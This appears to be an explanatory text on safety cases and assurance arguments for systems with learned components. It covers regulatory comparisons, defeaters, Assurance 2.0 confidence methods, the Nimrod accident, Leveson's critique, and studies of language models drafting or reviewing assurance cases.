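In Britain, a nuclear operator's safety case must be adequate whatever technology the plant uses, so it must cover any learned component. ONR, the regulator, can challenge the argument without waiting for a standard on machine learning. The operator therefore bears the burden of proof with no accepted method to rely on, and will probably find it easier to keep the component out of the most critical functions.

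### The sectors compared

The table shows the requirements as of December 2026. The explanation column includes any duty to make a system's behaviour understandable, even where the word "explanation" does not appear in the rules.

| Sector and main rules | Is a safety case required? | Who assesses it? | Data | Explanation | Human oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles: UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes | National approval authority | Credible tests, with the limits of simulators documented | Description of responses to failures; recorded driving data | Safe handover where a person must be ready to drive | Prompt, follow-up and annual reports |
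| Aircraft: EASA's proposal | Not by that name; applicants show that they meet objectives | Aviation authority | Checks on data as part of learning assurance | For engineers, investigators and users | Depends on the AI level | Recording and continuing safety assessment |
| Machinery: EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | No; risk assessment and technical file | Independent body for self-evolving safety functions | Description of data and testing for sensor-controlled machines | Records of safety decisions | People can correct self-evolving machines at any time | Safety-decision data kept for one year |
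| Medical devices: EU device law, with the AI Act from August 2028 | No; risk file and clinical evidence | Independent body for most diagnostic software | Relevant, representative and as complete as possible | Information that helps users interpret outputs | Users can overrule the system and are aware of automation bias | Manufacturer's surveillance after sale |
| Nuclear plants: British site licences | Yes | ONR | Whatever the argument needs | Whatever the argument needs | Justified in the case | Case reviewed throughout the plant's life |

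## How much confidence the argument deserves

A manufacturer can satisfy every rule that requires a safety case and still submit a bad argument, so reviewers have to decide how much of the argument to believe. Engineers have developed several methods to help them, but none has been proven.

### The safety argument and the confidence argument

A safety argument explains why the system is safe, and a confidence argument explains why anyone should believe its evidence and reasoning. In the packing hall, "the arm stops within a third of a second" belongs to the safety argument, and "the testers checked their timer against a reference clock" belongs to the confidence argument. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the two because mixing them makes it hard to follow how the system controls its hazards.

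GSN connects them with assurance claim points, small black squares on the arrows of the safety argument. Each square refers to a confidence argument about that arrow. It can sit in three places:

- **Between a claim and its subclaims:** why are the subclaims enough?
- **Between a claim and its evidence:** why is the evidence trustworthy and relevant?
- **Between a claim and its context:** why is the description or assumption correct?

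In the packing hall's case, a square on the arrows below G2 would have required someone to explain why detecting people at the boundary and stopping in time are enough. That person might then have thought of the technician already inside the cell.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason for doubting part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim might be false, an undermining defeater is a reason evidence might be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is good.

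Suppose a driverless shuttle carries parts across a factory yard. Its developer claims that in daylight the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian on at most one approach in 1,000. The evidence is a test in which 60 volunteers walked in front of the shuttle a total of 3,000 times without a miss. That is just enough to support the claim at 95% confidence if the approaches were independent and typical of the yard. A reviewer raises three doubts.

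| Kind | Doubt | What the developer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The detector misses people pushing tall trolleys. | In new tests, it misses 9 of 200. | Sustained |
| Undermining | The test log may record misses as successes. | Video of all 3,000 approaches shows no such errors. | Refuted |
| Undercutting | The volunteers expected the shuttle, so workers may move less predictably. | Yard video shows workers occasionally turning back suddenly, and tests cannot cover every such movement. | Accepted as a residual doubt |

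If 5% of the people in the yard push trolleys, they alone account for 2.25 misses per 1,000 approaches (5% × 4.5%), more than twice the limit. The factory therefore gives trolleys a separate path, and the developer narrows the claim to people without trolleys. The case then needs evidence that people with trolleys use that path.

Watching every recording to address the second doubt takes 25 hours, at 30 seconds each. The developer might have preferred to check a random 300, but even if that sample contained no misses, it would rule out only error rates above about 1%, so the full log could still contain 30 misses.

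The site manager accepts the third doubt because the shuttle travels at walking pace and its bumper stops it on contact, and she records this reason. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording both the reason and the assumptions behind such a decision, especially when someone dismisses a doubt. If the factory later raises the shuttle's speed, its engineers will know which doubt to reopen.

### Eliminative argumentation

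In eliminative argumentation, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, this search for doubts is the main way of building a case. Authors list reasons why a claim might be false and try to eliminate them one at a time, including doubts about the evidence they use. Confidence grows as they eliminate more doubts.

Its developers suggested reporting the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. For the shuttle, that would be two out of three. The count does not show how serious the remaining doubt is, and it depends on who wrote the list. An author could add seven easy doubts, answer them, and report nine out of ten. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

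### Assurance 2.0

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a stricter standard in a framework called Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines a case's logic, the probability that its claims are true, the doubts people have raised, and the risks that remain. The aim is indefeasible confidence, which means that the people making the case have considered every credible doubt so thoroughly that they are confident none could change the decision. They may leave some doubts unresolved, provided they have identified them and judged the risk to be negligible.

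Each reasoning step must be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. A "side-claim" states any extra condition this requires. In the packing hall, G2 would need a side-claim such as "nobody is inside the cell when the arm starts". That condition is false during some restarts, and stating it lets a reviewer challenge it.

Evidence also needs two steps. The first establishes what somebody measured, such as "the detector made no misses in 100 approaches". The second establishes something useful, such as "the detector is good enough for the yard". To judge the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were true than if it were false. One measure is:

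log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A good detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing 100 approaches without a miss, and a bad one that misses one in 500 has an 82% chance. Passing is only 1.2 times as likely for the good detector, so the test is nearly useless for telling the two apart. With 3,000 approaches, the chances are 74% and 0.25%, and passing is about 300 times as likely for the good detector.

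Assurance 2.0 is hard to apply to learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, and their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, even with current explanation methods. The framework can still help find gaps in the shuttle's assurance case, but the shuttle's developer would struggle to argue that no credible doubt about the detector could change the decision.

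### Ten premises at 95%

Some researchers want to express confidence in an argument as a number. Suppose a claim needs ten premises to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The result surprises people because each premise looks solid, but it depends heavily on the doubts being independent. Confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 50%, if the ten 5% doubts concern entirely different possibilities and so add up, or as high as 95%, if they all concern the same possibility. Complete overlap is realistic when ten test results rely on the same simulator, because one error in the simulator could make all ten wrong.

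The calculation also leaves out unstated premises. Suppose the argument depends on an unstated premise that the list of hazards is complete, and the reviewer would be only 60% sure of that. Including it lowers confidence in the whole argument from 60% to 36%. Worse, an author can raise the result by deleting a premise, since nine premises at 95% each give 63%.

In some arguments, extra premises should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider two ways of showing that a program contains no unreachable code. A reviewer is 95% confident in the testing and 90% confident in an automatic analysis of the code. If the methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5% (5% × 10%), so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying the two confidences, as if both methods had to be right, would give 85.5%, and a reviewer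 can't tell from the percentages alone which formula to use.

A confidence of 60% does not mean that an accident has a 40% chance of happening, because a system can be safe even if the argument for it is faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to connect the two:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly risk of a serious accident is one in 10,000 if the argument is right and one in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about six in 10,000, and most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The difficulty is finding a credible value for the risk if the argument is wrong.

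### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested 12 published methods at NASA. Where they could, they reproduced each method's own example and then changed it to see whether the answer stayed sensible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. Of the papers describing the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

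When a method averages confidence across hazards, good evidence about some can hide missing evidence about others. If an argument covers 20 hazards, with 95% confidence for 19 of them and zero for the last, the overall confidence is about 90%, even though the remaining hazard could still kill someone.

With another method, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third kind of counterexample showed that the calculated confidence can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same.

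Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers would reject an argument with an uncontrolled hazard before anyone calculated an average. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.01% confidence in the list would leave almost none in the conclusion. They consider the third example contrived because evidence divided into ten parts should give less confidence in each part.

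The reply is reasonable, but it makes the number depend on a human judgement of soundness, and reviewers can get that wrong. It also does not supply the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for to show that the results are trustworthy. The two studies they found were weak. In one, the judgements of 31 master's students differed from the method's results about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers. In the other, 21 safety experts gave their opinion of a method after a presentation.

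In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby calculated confidence mainly by multiplying, but in 2025 they stopped recommending that for general use because it gave very low results whatever the shape of the argument. They now use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, which is easier to defend than using them as a pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that practitioners are generally sceptical of existing numerical methods, though one who had used Bayesian networks found that experts could give useful estimates.

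### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct near one of the tanks. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who wrote the actual case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. The case rated a fuel leak as "improbable",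 meaning that one might happen to a single aircraft in the life of the fleet, but the fleet was having about 40 leaks a year.

The leak records existed before the crash, and a reviewer could have used them as a rebutting defeater without any new theory of confidence. The independent adviser was supposed to catch such mistakes but didn't, which shows that an assessor's signature gives little assurance without evidence of what the assessor examined.

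Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and that the people who operate the equipment should write them where possible. He also called for an independent authority for military airworthiness, and the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The Ministry reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it, as Feakins and colleagues note. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believe.

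### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. On this view, the Nimrod case failed in a predictable way. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does.

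Supporters of safety cases answer that a good case already includes this search. Eliminative argumentation starts from reasons a claim might be false, and Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias. But developers under pressure to release a product will still tend to choose doubts they can answer. Someone outside the project should therefore raise some of the doubts and decide whether the answers are good enough.

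Leveson's alternative is also limited. Hazard analysis can list every way the shuttle might hit someone, but somebody still has to decide when the controls are good enough and explain why. That explanation is a safety argument, even if nobody calls it a safety case. Her objection therefore applies more strongly to how people write safety cases than to having an argument at all.

### Do safety cases work?

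Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is a lack of robust evidence that they work. Industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible. Commercial aviation became very safe mainly through prescribed processes, so good results do not require a formal safety case.

It would be difficult to test a whole safety-case regime fairly, because serious accidents are rare and a country that introduces safety cases after a disaster usually changes much else as well, as Britain did offshore. Researchers can more easily test whether reviewers notice bad arguments. They could plant 20 known flaws in a case, such as a test result for the wrong software version, and count how many a review team finds. If the team found 18, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%, and the result would apply only to similar flaws.

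There is little published evidence on how well reviewers would catch errors in a safety argument. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found enough logical fallacies to build a taxonomy of them. Their study shows that mistakes get into finished documents, but it did not measure how often reviewers catch them.

Experts also disagree about which doubts are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters generated by a language model for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. The experts scored how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where it was wrong and why it mattered. For the cruise control, they gave the same score for "why" in 42 of 75 cases (56%), about what chance would produce. Agreement on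 the other ratings was better but never strong. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts rated individual doubts, so these results do not show how often two experts would disagree about a whole assurance case.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so developers are interested in having language models write or check them. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed 14 works from before mid-2025. The main uses were writing arguments, suggesting defeaters and translating arguments into formal logic. Eight papers tested a model's performance, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown the idea to be effective.

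Some papers tested only whether a model knew the notation, for example by asking how many elements GSN has, which a model can answer by repeating a manual. Others compared a model's output with arguments or defeaters written by people. In one, a model looked for defeaters for 58 propositions about CERN's collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the examples were small, and some had been published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been recalling them. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, were ordinary hazards that a safety analysis should find anyway.

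Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) give more detailed evidence on reviewing in *LLMs as Judges*. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for a driverless car. They used three kinds of prompt, four review criteria and five runs, which produced 960 reviews. One human assessor rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5.

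Detailed instructions and an example improved the reviews, but many were more informative than useful. Using them to criticise the arguments, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.1 for informativeness and 3.0 for usefulness. The models made several kinds of error:

- **Invented content:** They sometimes referred to parts of the argument that did not exist.
- **Missed gaps:** They did not reliably notice claims that the author had marked as undeveloped.
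- **False alarms:** They criticised references to outside documents that the researchers had not given them.
- **Confusion over labels:** Two claims about the pump shared the label G3. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although one had it.

The four models also disagreed with one another about the quality of the cases. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure of agreement for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These results show which mistakes to test for, but not how often a current model would make them, because current models are far more capable than these four.

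Software can also rate the defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier that achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. They trained it on defeaters that both experts had rated the same, which are probably the easier ones. A classifier that copies experts can make ratings more consistent, but its agreement with them is not evidence that they were right.

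Even a much better model could make a safety case worse if people stopped thinking about the system. Graydon and Lehman argue that the thinking is the hard part of writing a case, and that checking a machine's draft is a different job from working out the argument. An engineer who accepts a fluent explanation of why the boundary scanner is sufficient may never picture the technician inside the cell. Graydon and Lehman also note that it may be right to compare the model with people who have a good checklist of common defeaters, rather than with people working without help.

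Microsoft, meanwhile, has a tool that drafts nuclear safety documents, and *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for Idaho National Laboratory to evaluate it. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI for this work, may later have to justify not using it.

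The planted-flaw test could show when that point has come. A developer could give copies of the same flawed case to engineers with a checklist, to a current model, and to engineers working with the model, then count the flaws each finds and the false alarms each raises. If a model wrote the case, the test should also include review by a different model or by people, since a model may overlook the same gap twice.
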